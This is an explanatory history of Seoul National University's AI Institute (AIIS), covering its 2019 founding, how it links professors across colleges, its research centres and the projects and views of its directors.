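# The founding and early history of Seoul National University's AI Institute (AIIS)

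## What is the AI Institute, and why did Seoul National University found it in 2019?

The Artificial Intelligence Institute of Seoul National University (AIIS, 서울대학교 AI연구원) is a research institute for professors from across the university who develop artificial intelligence or use it in their own fields. Seoul National University (SNU) founded it in November 2019. SNU is a public university in South Korea with its main campus in Gwanak, a district in the south of Seoul, and it teaches subjects from engineering and medicine to law and music. In *Greeting*, the welcome page of SNU's graduate programme in AI, Kang calls the university "the nation's leading higher education institution".

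SNU professors belong to departments within colleges, so a computer scientist and a surgeon who both work with neural networks may have no official reason to meet. AIIS is meant to give them one. *X+AI*, a page on AIIS's applied research, defines the institute as an "intercollegiate research institute". Its members come from several colleges, keep their department posts and hold a second role at AIIS. The institute divides their work into Core AI, which is research on methods such as machine learning, computer vision, robotics and chips, and X+AI, which applies AI in another discipline, the X. One of the X+AI professors, Rha Jong-Youn of the Department of Consumer and Child Studies, has written on the conflict between privacy and personalisation for shoppers using location-based services. When the LG group signed a research agreement with the institute in June 2020, LG (2020) listed medicine,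 new drugs, finance, the humanities, media, education, materials and chemistry among the fields where AIIS members were applying AI. A separate body, the graduate programme that Kang heads, handles degree teaching.

### South Korea after AlphaGo

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in a Go match in Seoul. Programmers had long found Go, a board game, much harder than chess.

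In October 2019, a month before AIIS began, Kim Jin-hyung (김진형, 2019) called the match a paradoxical piece of luck for Korea in the slides *인공지능은 한국에게 기회일까 위협일까?* ("Is artificial intelligence an opportunity or a threat for Korea?"). Kim, a professor at the science and technology university KAIST, presumably meant that the defeat had startled the country into taking AI seriously. The slides also quote Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, who advised President Moon Jae-in on 4 July 2019 that Korea should concentrate on AI, first, second and third.

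There is little evidence that the AlphaGo match led directly to the institute's founding. The computer scientist Byoung-Tak Zhang, the first director of AIIS, did mention AlphaGo at the institute's first anniversary symposium in December 2020, according to the Korean technology newspaper ETNews. He used it as an example of what AI still lacked, since AlphaGo could neither look at the board nor put down a stone. That explains a line of research better than it explains why a university would set up a new body three and a half years after the match. The events of 2019 are more likely to explain the founding.

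### The government's AI graduate schools

In January 2019 twelve universities applied to South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT to run government-funded graduate schools of AI. On 4 March the ministry chose KAIST, Korea University and Sungkyunkwan University. Jun (2019) reported in The Korea Times that ministry officials justified the programme by the need for highly qualified specialists and by other countries' efforts. They cited the $1 billion that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had put into an AI college and China's aim of opening 50 AI colleges and research centres. Korea University's *KU establishes "Graduate School of AI"* (2019) describes the purpose more narrowly as training people to doctoral level. The university's programme manager, Lee Seong-Whan, said that Korea lacked AI experts compared with the United States, Europe and China.

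Sources differ on whether the government funding was for each university or for all three together. Jun reported that the government would spend 9 billion won (about $8 million) over five years on the three universities, and 19 billion over ten years if they passed their reviews, which reads like a total for all three. But Korea University expected up to 19 billion won for itself, and KAIST's *Success in Attracting a 2019 AI Graduate School* (2019) describes the 9 billion as an award to each winner. The amounts were more likely per university, since the universities knew what they had won.

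The winners' plans were large for their time. KAIST wanted to expand its AI teaching staff from 10 to 20 by 2023 and then open a college of AI. Sungkyunkwan planned to hire 15 instructors and work with 39 companies, including Samsung Electronics. Korea University intended to admit 50 students a year and to add an AI research centre once the graduate school was running. It also grouped applied work in health care, intelligent agents, gaming and autonomous driving under the heading "AI + X". So the idea behind SNU's X+AI label was already circulating in Seoul several months before AIIS existed.

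SNU was not among the three. It is unclear whether SNU applied, because neither Jun nor KAIST names the nine universities that lost. If it did not apply, its reasons are unknown. There is therefore too little evidence to describe AIIS as a substitute for a failed bid or as the result of a decision to do without the ministry.

SNU did build its own graduate teaching in the same period. A committee was preparing a graduate school of data science by July 2019, according to the staff appointments in *서울공대지* (2019), the magazine of Seoul National University College of Engineering. An Interdisciplinary Program in Artificial Intelligence followed in 2020. Kang explains that SNU's AI professors were "scattered" and that the programme would pool their abilities, which is close to the reason AIIS gives for its own existence. Seoul National University's *History & Vision* lists more than 100 AI professors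 and more than 200 laboratories applying AI on the campus.

Sources differ on when the teaching programme started. AIIS's *Timeline* dates the first semester from 1 March 2020, but the programme's own history puts the first students' arrival in the second semester of that year. Seoul National University's *컴퓨터공학부 2020학년도 대학원 후기모집 안내* (2020), an admissions notice from the computer science department, supports the later date for students. It announced that eight of the department's graduate places had moved to the "newly established" programme for that round, which took applications in late May. The move affected the student places of seven professors, including Zhang. The programme probably started formally in March and took its first students in the autumn.

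The government scheme, which first selected three universities, had selected twelve by 2021, with 933 master's and doctoral students enrolled, The Asia Business Daily reported. As of December 2025, SNU expected to merge the interdisciplinary programme and the data science school into a single Graduate School of AI, according to Maeil Business' *Korean universities race to build AI powerhouses as talent war intensifies*.

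### The engineering college and the AI committee

The push for an AI centre at SNU began before the ministry picked its winners. In the autumn of 2018 the College of Engineering opened an introductory course on AI, big data and connected devices for students outside computing. Eight professors taught it, to 70 students at first and to 100 the following spring. In an article about the course for the college's magazine, the emeritus professor Han Song-yeop, who helped to pay for it, mentions that the college had recently asked for help because it wanted to build an AI centre. It had asked the electronics manufacturer Kim Jeong-shik, and SNU accepted his gift of 50 billion won on 18 February 2019, two weeks before the ministry's announcement.

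Han took part in these events and had an interest in showing that a small course led to a big centre, but the order of dates does not depend on Han's judgement. Seoul National University College of Engineering's *Haedong Advanced Engineering Center*, a history of the building that the gift paid for, also dates the donation to February. Both accounts name MIT's new college as the model, the same example that the ministry had used. The gift was more than two and a half times what the government was offering any one winner over ten years, so SNU had the means to do something about AI whatever happened in the graduate school competition.

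SNU's president, Oh Se-jung, attended the signing in February with the engineering dean, Cha Kook-heon, and about ten professors. This is the only one of Oh's actions in this story with a firm date. A president would normally have a say in creating a university-wide committee or institute, but the magazine's account of the gift does not describe what Oh decided about either.

The SNU AI committee (AI위원회) came next and was separate from the institute that followed it. Its known members all began their terms on 1 August 2019, so it very likely started work that day. The chair was Choi Yang-hee, a computer science professor who had been South Korea's science minister at the time of the AlphaGo match. The other four known members were Zhang, Cha Kook-heon, the electrical engineer Cha Sang-kyun and the materials scientist Yoon Eui-joon. That October, Cha Sang-kyun also took charge of preparing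 the data science school. All five members' names come from the engineering college's list of appointments, which would leave out anyone from medicine, law or the humanities.

What the committee did in its first months is harder to establish. Han, writing at the beginning of November 2019, connects it with the new building, saying that SNU had launched an AI committee and was putting up a "Haedong AI Center". Haedong is Kim Jeong-shik's pen name and the name of his foundation. Construction had not yet begun when Han wrote. The university had settled on a site only in October, and the builders did not break ground until March 2022. The institute appeared a week after Han's column, just over three months after the committee began, with a committee member as its director. It is a fair guess that the committee planned the institute or at least approved it, but nothing shows which of the two Choi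 did.

Choi's term as chair ended on 31 August 2020, eleven months before those of the other four. Retirement may be the reason, since the computer science department's notice that spring listed Choi among the professors with less than five years left to serve. By December 2020 Noh Dong-young had taken over.

### The stated reasons, and the likely ones

People at SNU explained why they founded the institute mostly after it had opened, so their statements mix their original reasons with uses they found for it later. The plainest statement is the institute's own, which describes AIIS as "committed to integrating and supporting AI-related research" and as a hub for both Core AI and X+AI. On this account, SNU already had the talent but lacked something to connect it.

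A second reason was to involve people who were not AI researchers. At the anniversary symposium, Noh said that AIIS had drawn in professors who were interested in AI but had lacked the chance to join interdisciplinary research, and hoped that it would become a place for everyone to study AI. This would increase the number of people at SNU who do AI research, in addition to connecting existing specialists.

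Zhang told ETNews in October 2020 that engineering alone could not finish one of the institute's main projects, an attempt to have machines learn as infants do. Zhang said the project would also need medicine, biology, psychology and music. If that is right, an AI laboratory inside the engineering college would have been poorly suited to the work, though the director of a cross-college institute could be expected to make this argument.

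At the symposium, Choi, the committee's first chair, mostly made requests of SNU rather than giving reasons for the institute. Choi wanted the university to do more than publish papers and produce graduates, and asked it to work with companies on their difficulties and take the lead on the institutions, laws and ethics of AI.

The circumstances suggest that rivalry was also a motive, although none of these statements mentions it. Three other universities had just won government funding and the title of the country's first AI graduate schools. SNU also trailed the strongest of them, KAIST, at the field's main conferences. KAIST's *Facts and Figures* ranks KAIST 11th in the world and SNU 44th by number of papers at two leading machine learning conferences in 2018. KAIST chose this measure and does well on it, so the ranking should not settle which university was better at AI. It also counts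 only the kind of work that SNU calls Core AI. SNU had an advantage in applications because it had a medical school, a law school and a humanities college, and an institute open to every college was a sensible way to use that advantage. This explanation is inferred from SNU's position in 2019, and no founder is on record as making the argument.

### November or December

According to its timeline, AIIS was founded on 8 November 2019 and held its opening symposium, "AI Beyond Virtual to Real", on 4 December. It held another symposium, "Toward Brain-like AI", on 30 December. The first title matches the complaint about AlphaGo, that AI worked in closed, virtual worlds but could not yet cope with the physical one.

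The institute's timeline dates its founding to 8 November 2019 and its public opening, marked by a symposium, to 4 December. LG's June 2020 announcement dates the founding to December 2019, and an ETNews report on the anniversary dates it to 4 December. ETNews mistook the public opening for the legal or administrative founding, and LG most likely did the same. The timeline is more reliable because it comes from the institute and lists the two events separately, while the other accounts give only one.

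AIIS probably contributed to the mix-up by holding its anniversary symposiums in December, the first on 1 December 2020 and the fifth on 3 December 2024.

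## How does the institute join professors from different colleges?

SNU's central administration runs AIIS as a 본부주관 연구원, roughly a "headquarters-run institute", so on paper the engineering dean has no more claim on it than the humanities dean. Professors who join hold the title of affiliated faculty (겸무연구원).

The Korean title for affiliated faculty is easily confused with 겸임교원. In the 2014 version of SNU's rule on part-time and visiting faculty, 겸임교원 are people who work outside SNU, such as at a company or government body, and teach or do research there part-time. Affiliated faculty at AIIS already work for SNU. The same rule has a category of research faculty for institutes, so AIIS can probably take on some researchers of its own. Its professors, however, come from the departments.

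### What AIIS does and what it leaves to departments

Departments seem to be responsible for hiring professors. At the School of Transdisciplinary Innovations, a newer teaching school at SNU, the dean decides how many professors to hire and in which fields after the school's personnel committee considers the matter. Under the school's hiring guideline, the dean is to weigh retirements, unfilled posts and the school's direction. The Graduate School of Data Science has a similar rule, under which the dean sets the number of posts for each department and the department heads propose the fields. If SNU wanted another professor of AI law, the law school would presumably make the appointment and would not need AIIS's agreement.

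Degrees work in much the same way. SNU's joint graduate major in applied data science involves departments from engineering, education, nursing, pharmacy and several other colleges. Its bylaw, amended in February 2026, still names one lead department, data science, and gives the university's degree regulation precedence over its own terms. SNU did not write these rules for AIIS, and the institute may have an informal say in appointments. But the rules assign posts and degrees to teaching bodies, and AIIS is not a teaching body.

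AIIS therefore has to give professors reasons to work together. It chooses and supports research groups, and looks for outside partners whose problems need more than one discipline. It signed agreements with the National Assembly Library in June 2020, the Board of Audit and Inspection (the state's auditor) in March 2023, and the Korea Transport Institute in July 2023. These agreements are only promises to cooperate, and it is uncertain how many led to research.

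The shared programmes are better documented. AIIS started an online lecture series in May 2020, opened a summer school on 10 August and held its first X+AI workshop two weeks later. Its first research internship drew 26 applicants for every place. From 2021 to 2023 it held a retreat each spring and autumn, which may have been one of the main ways professors met colleagues from other colleges. Since March 2022 the institute has also run a course for chief executives. Its brochure for the fifth class in 2026, *서울대학교 AI최고경영자과정*, divides the syllabus into Core AI and X+AI, as the institute does its research.

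### Core AI and X+AI

The Core AI areas that recur in the institute's directory and brochure are:

- learning and reasoning
- vision and perception
- language and cognition
- brain and mind
- robotics and action
- autonomous driving
- human-AI interaction
- data intelligence
- AI platform
- AI security
- AI law and ethics

"AI platform" refers to work on the computing systems that run AI programs. AIIS's *Core AI* describes this work as making them more productive, more energy-efficient and easier to scale up. Law and ethics is unusual on the list because it is not a technical method.

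AIIS's directory of applied AI research, *AI 응용연구(X+AI)*, lists each professor's college and department, Core AI areas, and fields of application. For example, Min Kyung-bok (민경복), a professor of preventive medicine, has "Data Intelligence" as a Core AI area and medicine and environmental health as fields of application. Min's projects include using health data from mobile devices to predict warning signs in people exposed to fine dust.

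A professor can belong to the institute without a Core AI area. The directory lists none for an economist who studies how countries catch up technologically, a finance professor, and a philosopher who works on metaphysics. It also lists several computer scientists and a civil engineer who works on traffic under the humanities and social sciences. A few entries, such as "AI and Labor Force", match no standard area, which suggests that professors filled in their own entries.

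Much of the work listed in the directory is older than the institute. The psychologist Kim Cheong-tag (김청택), for example, published with Zhang in 2015. So the directory is good evidence that people in many SNU departments did work related to AI, but much weaker evidence that AIIS brought them together.

### Who governs it

A director heads the institute. On 1 December 2022, AIIS appointed two deputies from different departments. Park Jaeheung, from the Department of Intelligence and Information, became deputy for research, and Park Jin-Ho, from Korean Language and Literature, became deputy for planning.

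There is also a steering committee, which met for the first time on 27 July 2020 and for the second on 22 February 2021. Its powers are unclear, and so is its exact membership. AIIS has published a list of 19 professors that opens with Zhang and the two deputies and may well be the committee at a later date. Five of the 19 are from engineering departments and three from Intelligence and Information. The other eleven each come from a different department:

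- Korean literature
- German literature
- philosophy
- law
- business
- textiles
- physics
- statistics
- brain and cognitive sciences
- medicine
- pharmacy

If this is the governing body, technical departments do not have a majority on it.

### The research groups and centres

The institute's first research groups held their kick-off meeting on 16 June 2020, and by December there were ten centres. These are probably the ten listed on AIIS's *Groups* page, which names a leader for each. The page is undated, so some of the leaders it names may have replaced earlier ones.

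| Group or centre | Leader | Leader's department or college |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical AI Research Group | Chun Jung Hee | Mathematical Sciences |
| R.E.A.L. Intelligence Center | Lee Inah | Brain and Cognitive Sciences |
| Human-AI Interaction | Lee Joon | Intelligent System |
| AI System Development | Kim Jangwoo | Electrical and Computer Engineering |
| Ethical, Legal, Social Issues in AI | Chun Hyundeuk | Philosophy |
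| Pharma + AI | Cha Hyuck-Jin | Pharmacy |
| AI Health and Care | Kim Hongsoo | Public Health |
| Finance and Management AI | Yoo Byungjoon | Business Administration |
| Language + AI | Lee Ho-Young | Linguistics |
| Education × AI | Jang Dayk | College of Liberal Studies |

Only one of the ten leaders belongs to a department with engineering in its name. This looks deliberate, because SNU had plenty of engineers who could have led more of the groups. Even the groups closest to Core AI draw on other subjects. The R.E.A.L. Intelligence Center (recognition, explainability, adaptation and learning) criticises most AI for imitating human thought only superficially, and aims to borrow from how real brains organise what they perceive and remember.

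The health and care centre shows how a department outside engineering takes part. Kim Hongsoo of the Department of Public Health leads the centre, which aims to develop, evaluate and spread AI that helps people stay well and get good care in ageing societies. Computer scientists can do much of the development. Kim's department can contribute expertise as well as data, because judging whether a tool improves an old person's care is closer to the usual work of public health researchers.

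The centre held a conference on 15 December 2020, six months after the kick-off. It began a series of webinars in October 2023 and held a symposium that December. Students who want a degree in a similar mix of subjects need to enrol elsewhere, for example in the joint major in applied data science, in which the Department of Public Health also takes part.

Other centres had smaller goals. Language + AI brought together linguists specialising in different languages to write a white paper as groundwork for software that processes Korean. The pharmacy centre wanted to find out whether AI could help with early drug development, when researchers look for candidate drugs and check that they have the right biological target.

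AIIS later turned this into a roughly yearly competition. Its timeline lists the launch of the "3rd Leading & Innovative AI Research Center" on 15 July 2022 and of the 4th on 7 July 2023. The numbers almost certainly refer to rounds rather than centres, since ten centres already existed and one round a year from 2020 would make 2022 the third. Another kick-off followed on 11 July 2024. Results presentations took place in February 2023 and February 2025, so groups apparently had about seven months to produce results. That is short for research across disciplines, although some groups may have received support for more than one round.

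The Human-Centered AI Center with Carnegie Mellon University did not come out of these rounds. The institute recorded its opening on 13 February 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Establishing Research Centers and Opening Cloud Services... Universities Are 'Studying AI Intensively'* presented the centre as a way for SNU to strengthen its AI research and show its results abroad.

### Ethics, law and safety

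Ethics was a small part of AIIS from early on, as one of the eleven areas of Core AI and one of the ten centres. The Center for Ethical, Legal, Social Issues in AI probably began with the other groups in June 2020. Its leader, Chun Hyundeuk, is a philosopher, and the team includes legal scholars, psychologists and social scientists. They study the use of AI in medicine, finance and the military, and compare AI ethics guidelines to propose a general framework suited to Korea. AIIS co-hosted a webinar on AI ethics with the internet company Naver in February 2021 and held a symposium on ethical, legal and social issues in September 2023.

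The professors who registered under AI law and ethics include specialists in civil, criminal and international law and several philosophers, but also a professor of sports marketing and one of international corporate finance. For many, the label seems to reflect an interest in the field more than research in it. The international lawyer's listed papers, for instance, are about fishing subsidies and investment disputes. Kim Hyun-seop (김현섭), a philosopher who works on ethics and law, is an exception. Kim had been working on responsibility for AI, with education ministry funding, since July 2019, four months before AIIS existed.

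The institute also has a Center for Trustworthy AI. It is not among the ten in the table, so it most likely came later, but its founding date and first leader are unclear.

None of this makes AIIS an AI safety institute. Its ethics centre studies AI's effects on society, a subject that overlaps with AI safety but is distinct from it. Its "AI security" area covers computer security and antivirus technology, according to the executive course. Research on keeping very capable AI systems under human control does not appear as a separate area.

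### The teaching bodies, and the plan to merge them

AIIS leaves degree teaching to the Interdisciplinary Program in Artificial Intelligence, but the two overlap in practice because the same professors can work for both. The institute's theory group lists teaching and advising AI graduate students among its goals.

SNU has several such teaching bodies partly because of admission rules. The law caps how many students a university may admit, so when demand for computing rose, universities created new programmes beside the old departments. Asia Business Daily's *Universities Seek Ha Jungwoo's AI Leadership*, from July 2025, describes the result as many similar majors under different names. In the article, Lee Jehui, a computer science professor at SNU, complained that the organisations were "fragmented and scattered". Kang had used nearly the same word to describe the professors. AIIS and the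 interdisciplinary programme were both supposed to reduce this scattering, but by 2025 the number of teaching bodies had become part of the problem.

SNU's president, Yoo Honglim, had by then proposed a new AI college to Ha Jungwoo, the presidential office's head of AI planning. The plan to merge the interdisciplinary programme and the data science school, which Maeil Business reported in December 2025, also included new cross-disciplinary tracks. The newspaper did not list AIIS among the bodies to be merged. SNU's deliberative bodies had not yet begun their review, and the newspaper expected the school to take more than six months to open. An unnamed professor at KAIST, a rival university, told the paper that reorganising mattered less than giving good students room for original research. That is a fair warning about any reorganisation, including the one that produced AIIS.

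The merger had apparently not happened by the autumn of 2026. The Graduate School of Data Science amended its rule for hiring professors on 7 August, which it would have had less reason to do if it were about to close. It also ran the autumn examinations that students must pass before they submit a thesis, under 서울대학교 데이터사이언스대학원's *2026학년도 2학기 데이터사이언스대학원 석사‧박사학위 논문제출자격시험 시행계획* (2026). The examinations are weaker evidence, because even a school about to close has to examine its current students. It is unknown whether the review has started.

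Someone other than Yoo may now make the decision. 박 (2026) reported in November, in *제29대 총장 선출 톺아보기* ("A close look at the election of the 29th president"), that SNU was choosing a new president and that the candidates were promising to raise trillions of won for the university.

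## Who has directed the institute, and what did they want from it?

AIIS has had two known directors, both computer science professors at SNU. Byoung-Tak Zhang (장병탁) led the institute from its founding in 2019 until at least September 2025, and Lee Jae-wook (이재욱) was director by the end of October 2026. Zhang wanted machines to learn from the physical world as infants do, and promoted two research projects with that aim. In an interview soon after the earliest record of him as director, Lee talked mostly about the economy and what South Korea could export besides computer chips.

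### Zhang's years in the post

Zhang had 30 years of experience in machine learning by June 2020, according to the reporter Lee in the interview *[Work Revolution] "Do Not Fear the AI Era"*. His experience with robots probably had more influence on the direction he chose. ETNews reported in October 2020 that he had won the top prize at RoboCup, an international robotics competition, and first place at the World Robot Summit, which the Japanese government set up. His robot at the summit could quickly recognise various objects, pick them up and put them in a box. A small child can do the same without special training, and Zhang based much of his case for the institute's research on that contrast.

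The exact dates of Zhang's terms are unknown. Newspapers called him director in June, October and December 2020, in June 2023 and in September 2025, so he very likely served without a break for almost six years. SNU presumably renewed his appointment at least once. AIIS's published timeline lists the appointment of two deputies in December 2022, but no appointment or renewal of a director. Zhang may have begun a new term at the same time, three years after the institute's opening symposium, but that is only a guess.

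### A brain without a body

Zhang wanted AI that could see, hear, touch and act for itself. He told the anniversary symposium in December 2020 that current AI had a "brain" but no "body" with which to perceive the world and learn from it, ETNews reported. His remark that AlphaGo could not look at a Go board was part of this argument. In the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the program only chose the moves, and a person placed its stones.

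He also appealed to Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Computers can beat the best human players at chess and Go, yet engineers find it extremely hard to build a machine that senses and moves as well as a one-year-old. Zhang attributed this to evolution, which has had millions of years to develop the senses and movements of humans and animals. People use these abilities without thinking, which makes them difficult to write down as instructions for a machine. Zhang proposed having the machine learn them through experience, as a child does.

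The paradox is a good reason to expect that robots will be hard to build. Zhang's projects were also meant to make AI understand language and stories, but the paradox is a weaker reason to accept Zhang's argument that an AI needs a body for this. ETNews gave the example of the AI speakers then on sale, which often answered wrongly after a minute or two of conversation because they could not follow the context. Two years later ChatGPT, which had learned mostly from text and had no body, could follow much longer passages.

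Zhang told ETNews that the goal of AIIS was to teach AI by imitating a child's cognitive development, so that it could understand television dramas and react as people do. This describes his own research well but not the whole institute, since the centres for drug development and finance, for example, had no obvious use for AI that learned like a child. He also described AIIS more broadly as a place where talented people from across the country study AI and apply it to real life, which fits the ten centres better.

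### The Video Turing Test

In 1950 the English mathematician Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game" to judge whether a machine could pass for a human in written conversation. The Video Turing Test (VTT) extended the idea to film and television. Its researchers wanted an AI that could watch a video, understand the story and respond as a human viewer would.

To do this, the AI has to pick out meaningful behaviour from a long run of similar images, separate dialogue and important sounds from background noise, use everyday language, and keep track of time. Explaining why a character slams a door, for example, may require remembering a phone call from an earlier scene. A program that recognises the door and the character in each frame can still fail to explain the action.

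AIIS ran the project with MIT, Stanford University and the Technical University of Berlin. In October 2020 ETNews described the research as still at an early stage but gradually producing meaningful results. Its examples came from two SNU professors in related fields:

- Lee Kyeong-mu, an electrical engineer, had developed a way to sharpen low-resolution video, such as security camera footage, by recognising the surrounding objects.
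- Kim Gunhee, a computer scientist, had won a challenge that July with an AI that could understand instructions in ordinary language and design clothes from them.

By late 2020, the VTT project had foreign partners and some promising components, but no reported system that could understand a drama. ETNews saw a good chance that the project would use Lee Kyeong-mu's technique, which suggests that it had not yet done so. The technique also looked useful for self-driving cars, which need to recognise fast-moving objects and people. Kim's program combined images with language, as the VTT would have to, but following an instruction about a garment is much simpler than following a plot.

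### Baby Mind

Zhang himself led Baby Mind, which began with the question of whether AI could learn about the world the way a child does. Its model was the infant from birth to 24 months. Infants learn through their eyes, ears, mouth, hands and feet long before anyone can explain anything to them in words. Zhang expected a robot to learn faster if it could combine its senses. For instance, a robot that could already see and hear would learn about touch while picking up an object.

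AIIS designed its laboratories to resemble homes so that robots could learn from them. It planned for robots such as Pepper, SoftBank's humanoid, to practise household chores there 24 hours a day. ETNews also mentioned possible benefits for children, including teaching methods for those with disabilities and better learning materials for infants.

There is little evidence of results here either. Zhang's competition prizes show that he could build capable robots, but ETNews did not present them as products of Baby Mind. Its other example was the Exo-Glove Poly II, a soft robotic glove by the mechanical engineer Cho Kyu-jin. A disabled person wearing the glove and a pair of glasses with a camera looks at a cup. The AI recognises the cup, infers that the wearer needs to hold it and closes the glove gently around it. The device is useful and a good example of AI with a body of sorts, but the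 wearer supplies the intention and most of the understanding, whereas Baby Mind was supposed to find out how a machine could develop them.

At the December symposium, Zhang said robots would soon have both a brain and a body. ETNews reported on the home-like laboratories and the ambition behind them, but did not mention any chore that a robot had learned there.

### From infant learning to hospital robots

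It is unclear how either project ended. The AIIS timeline, which runs to February 2025, has no entry for the VTT or Baby Mind. This is only weak evidence that they failed, because the timeline mostly lists ceremonies, agreements and visits, and a successful research project could be missing from it.

The interest in robots and bodies continued. The institute held a symposium called "Insights from Biological Brains" in December 2020, and its timeline lists first place in an international AI robotics competition in July 2023. By 2026 AIIS was planning robots for hospitals and care homes as part of a project to bring AI into health care in Gangwon, a north-eastern province. 김 (2026) reported the plans in *[현장] 서울대 AI연구원 "강원 의료 AX 성공, GPU 집중 배치 관건"* ("SNU AI Institute: concentrated GPUs are the key to success for Gangwon's medical AI transformation").

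Kwak Nojun (곽노준), by then the deputy director for research, presented the plans in August 2026. They concern "physical AI", meaning systems that perceive and act in the world through a robot or another machine. The term is newer than "embodied AI" and covers much of the same work. AIIS intends to develop physical AI for robots that move patients, nurse them or assist in surgery. It also wants a single robot to do several jobs, so that factories can automate the production of medical devices made in many varieties and small numbers. In the city of Wonju, researchers would test care robots in places where people live, along with systems that detect a fall at home and call for help.

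Zhang's home-like laboratories had a similar purpose, and most of his December 2020 argument also applies to the Gangwon plans. But Zhang had criticised AI for being confined to virtual worlds, whereas Kwak wants to use one to train surgical robots. A surgical robot cannot learn by repeated trial and error on patients, as an infant can by dropping a cup, and data from real operations is hard to obtain. The institute would therefore simulate operations and the body's responses to them, and train the robots on the results.

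Zhang thought Baby Mind most needed help from other disciplines. Kwak still wants to bring those disciplines together, but his main request to the government was for a large number of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train AI models, in one data centre in Gangwon. He argued that Korea had good medical data and researchers, but that its GPUs were too scattered for anyone to train a large medical model from scratch. The government aims to start the project in 2028. Nothing in the plan traces its origins to Baby Mind, and many other institutions had become interested in robots by then, so the two programmes' similar aims don't prove that one led to the other.

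### Zhang on jobs and schools

As director, Zhang also commented publicly on AI. In the June 2020 interview, he said that people need not fear it, although he expected it to replace many jobs. Simple, repetitive work would go first, but experts such as doctors who read medical scans were also at risk. Physical work would be less affected because hardware would take considerable time to catch up with software. He predicted that jobs people do not want and AI cannot do, such as cleaning toilets, would become highly paid.

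This forecast follows from his view of AI as a brain without a body. It also depends on AI gaining a body slowly, yet his own laboratories were trying to teach robots to do housework. If Baby Mind had succeeded quickly, the cleaners would have had more reason to worry.

Zhang also argued from history that the car put many coachmen out of work but created jobs that nobody had foreseen, in factories, dealerships, road building and the drafting of regulations. The example shows that new work can appear, but not that there will be enough of it or that the people who lost their jobs will get it. Zhang accepted that the change would need managing. He wanted Korea to prepare for conflicts between employers and workers, as Germany had with a government white paper called "Labor 4.0", and to set up government programmes to teach people to use AI in every field.

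In June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT came out, Zhang spoke to a newspaper again, this time about education. He said in Asia Economy's *[AI Hegemony War Korea's Winning Move] "An Era of Learning AI Textbooks"* that rote learning would no longer work and that AI might become a basic school subject like Korean or mathematics. The government was then promoting an AI textbook that recommended material to suit each student's level. Zhang thought this was too narrow and wanted students to use AI as a tool for all their learning. He also wanted them to study the humanities and social sciences, because the original goal of AI research was to make "machines like humans" and mathematics and science alone were not enough for that.

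Zhang's most practical complaint was that the law capped student numbers while companies were short of AI staff. He called on the education ministry to take "extraordinary measures". SNU also lacked teaching assistants to help students with the practical work in the general AI courses it had opened.

### The change to Lee Jae-wook

ZDNet Korea, a technology news site, still called Zhang director in a headline on 9 September 2025. On 31 October 2026, the site named Lee Jae-wook as director in *[포토] 서울대 AI연구원 '제 5회 회장배 골프대회' 개최* (방, 2026), a photo report on a golf tournament for people who had taken the institute's course for chief executives.

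The change therefore took place at some point in those nearly fourteen months, but its exact date and the reason for it are unknown. Someone else may have held the post in between, although there is no sign of an interim director. When Kwak presented the Gangwon plans in August 2026, ZDNet Korea's report gave his title as deputy director and did not name the director. AIIS had been working on those plans with the province since the start of the year, so they may date from Zhang's time, from Lee's or from both.

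Lee, the director, teaches in computer science, as Zhang does. The "Lee, Jaewook" in an undated list of professors on the AIIS website is a different person, from the Department of Industrial Engineering.

### What Lee wants

Lee, aged 52, set out his priorities at the institute on 1 December 2026 in an interview with the newspaper Segye Ilbo, which published it a week later as *이재욱 서울대 AI연구원장 "반도체 '부품국가' 넘어 AI '풀스택' 체질 전환 이뤄내야" [세계초대석]* (이, 2026). In the headline, he calls for Korea to stop being a "parts country" for semiconductors and become a "full-stack" AI country. A stack is the set of layers a computing product depends on, which for AI run from chips through data centres and models to the services people use.

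The worldwide growth of the AI industry has brought a boom in demand for Korean chips, which Lee regards as an excellent opportunity to change the structure of Korea's economy. He thinks the country should develop from a chip exporter into an exporter of "intelligence", which presumably means AI models and services. Because the United States and China are competing for dominance with enormous amounts of money and people, he recommends "selection and concentration" (선택과 집중), a common Korean phrase for choosing a few strengths and putting most resources into them.

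These aims are in some tension, because a full stack covers every layer and concentration means leaving things out. Korea could pursue both by working at each layer but picking its products carefully, for example by building AI for particular industries instead of competing with American and Chinese companies on everything. The Gangwon project would be one way to do this. More than three months before Lee's interview, Kwak used similar reasoning to argue for putting the GPUs in one place to build a specialised medical model.

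Zhang's best-known statements as director were about how machines should learn, while Lee's are about national economic strategy. The occasions may explain much of the difference. Zhang was presenting research projects to a technology newspaper and to a symposium in the institute's first year. Lee was speaking during a chip boom to a general newspaper, which ran the interview as economic news. When Zhang was asked about the economy in 2020, he too called the arrival of AI potentially the greatest opportunity for Korea. He wanted the country to apply AI in all fields, whereas Lee favored concentration, but Zhang was talking about education and Lee about industrial strategy.

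Chips were among the institute's research areas before Lee's appointment. ETNews listed them in October 2020, along with robotics, language and the study of the brain. Lee's appointment came with no announced change to the research programme, and the robots in the August 2026 plans would also have fit Zhang's interests.

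## How did its membership and funding grow?

AIIS grew mainly by signing up existing SNU professors. It had about 270 of them seven months after its founding and about 300 in later counts. Its finances are harder to trace because it has no public annual budget. The biggest sums linked to it paid for an engineering building or were part of a partner company's research spending.

### Headcounts

LG (2020), the company's announcement of its research agreement with the institute, gives the earliest count. AIIS's *Industry Collaboration*, an undated page for companies that mentions an office opened in January 2021, gives the next. A later brochure from the institute gives the highest figures.

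| Date | Professors | Researchers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | about 270 | about 2,000 | LG |
| January 2021 or later | 300 | 2,000 | AIIS web page |
| Later | about 300, from 72 departments | 3,000 | AIIS brochure |

The number of professors rose by about a tenth and the number of researchers by half. Neither LG nor AIIS says who counts as a researcher. The figure probably includes graduate students and staff in the professors' laboratories, so it could have risen because those laboratories grew or because AIIS began to count more people.

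Professors affiliated with AIIS hold the role alongside their existing post, so 30 more of them need not mean any new salaries. Affiliation is also easy to obtain. According to AIIS's *Research Support*, a professor from any college emails a consent form to the institute, which forwards it to the professor's college. The college then asks SNU's president to make the appointment. LG called AIIS the largest AI research organisation in South Korea, which may be true by the number of affiliated professors. But its 270 professors are not comparable with the 20 teaching staff that KAIST wanted for its AI school, because KAIST was counting posts in the school itself.

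The institute may also have had few people left to recruit. SNU has about 100 AI professors and about 200 laboratories that apply AI. If each laboratory has one professor, that makes about 300 potential members.

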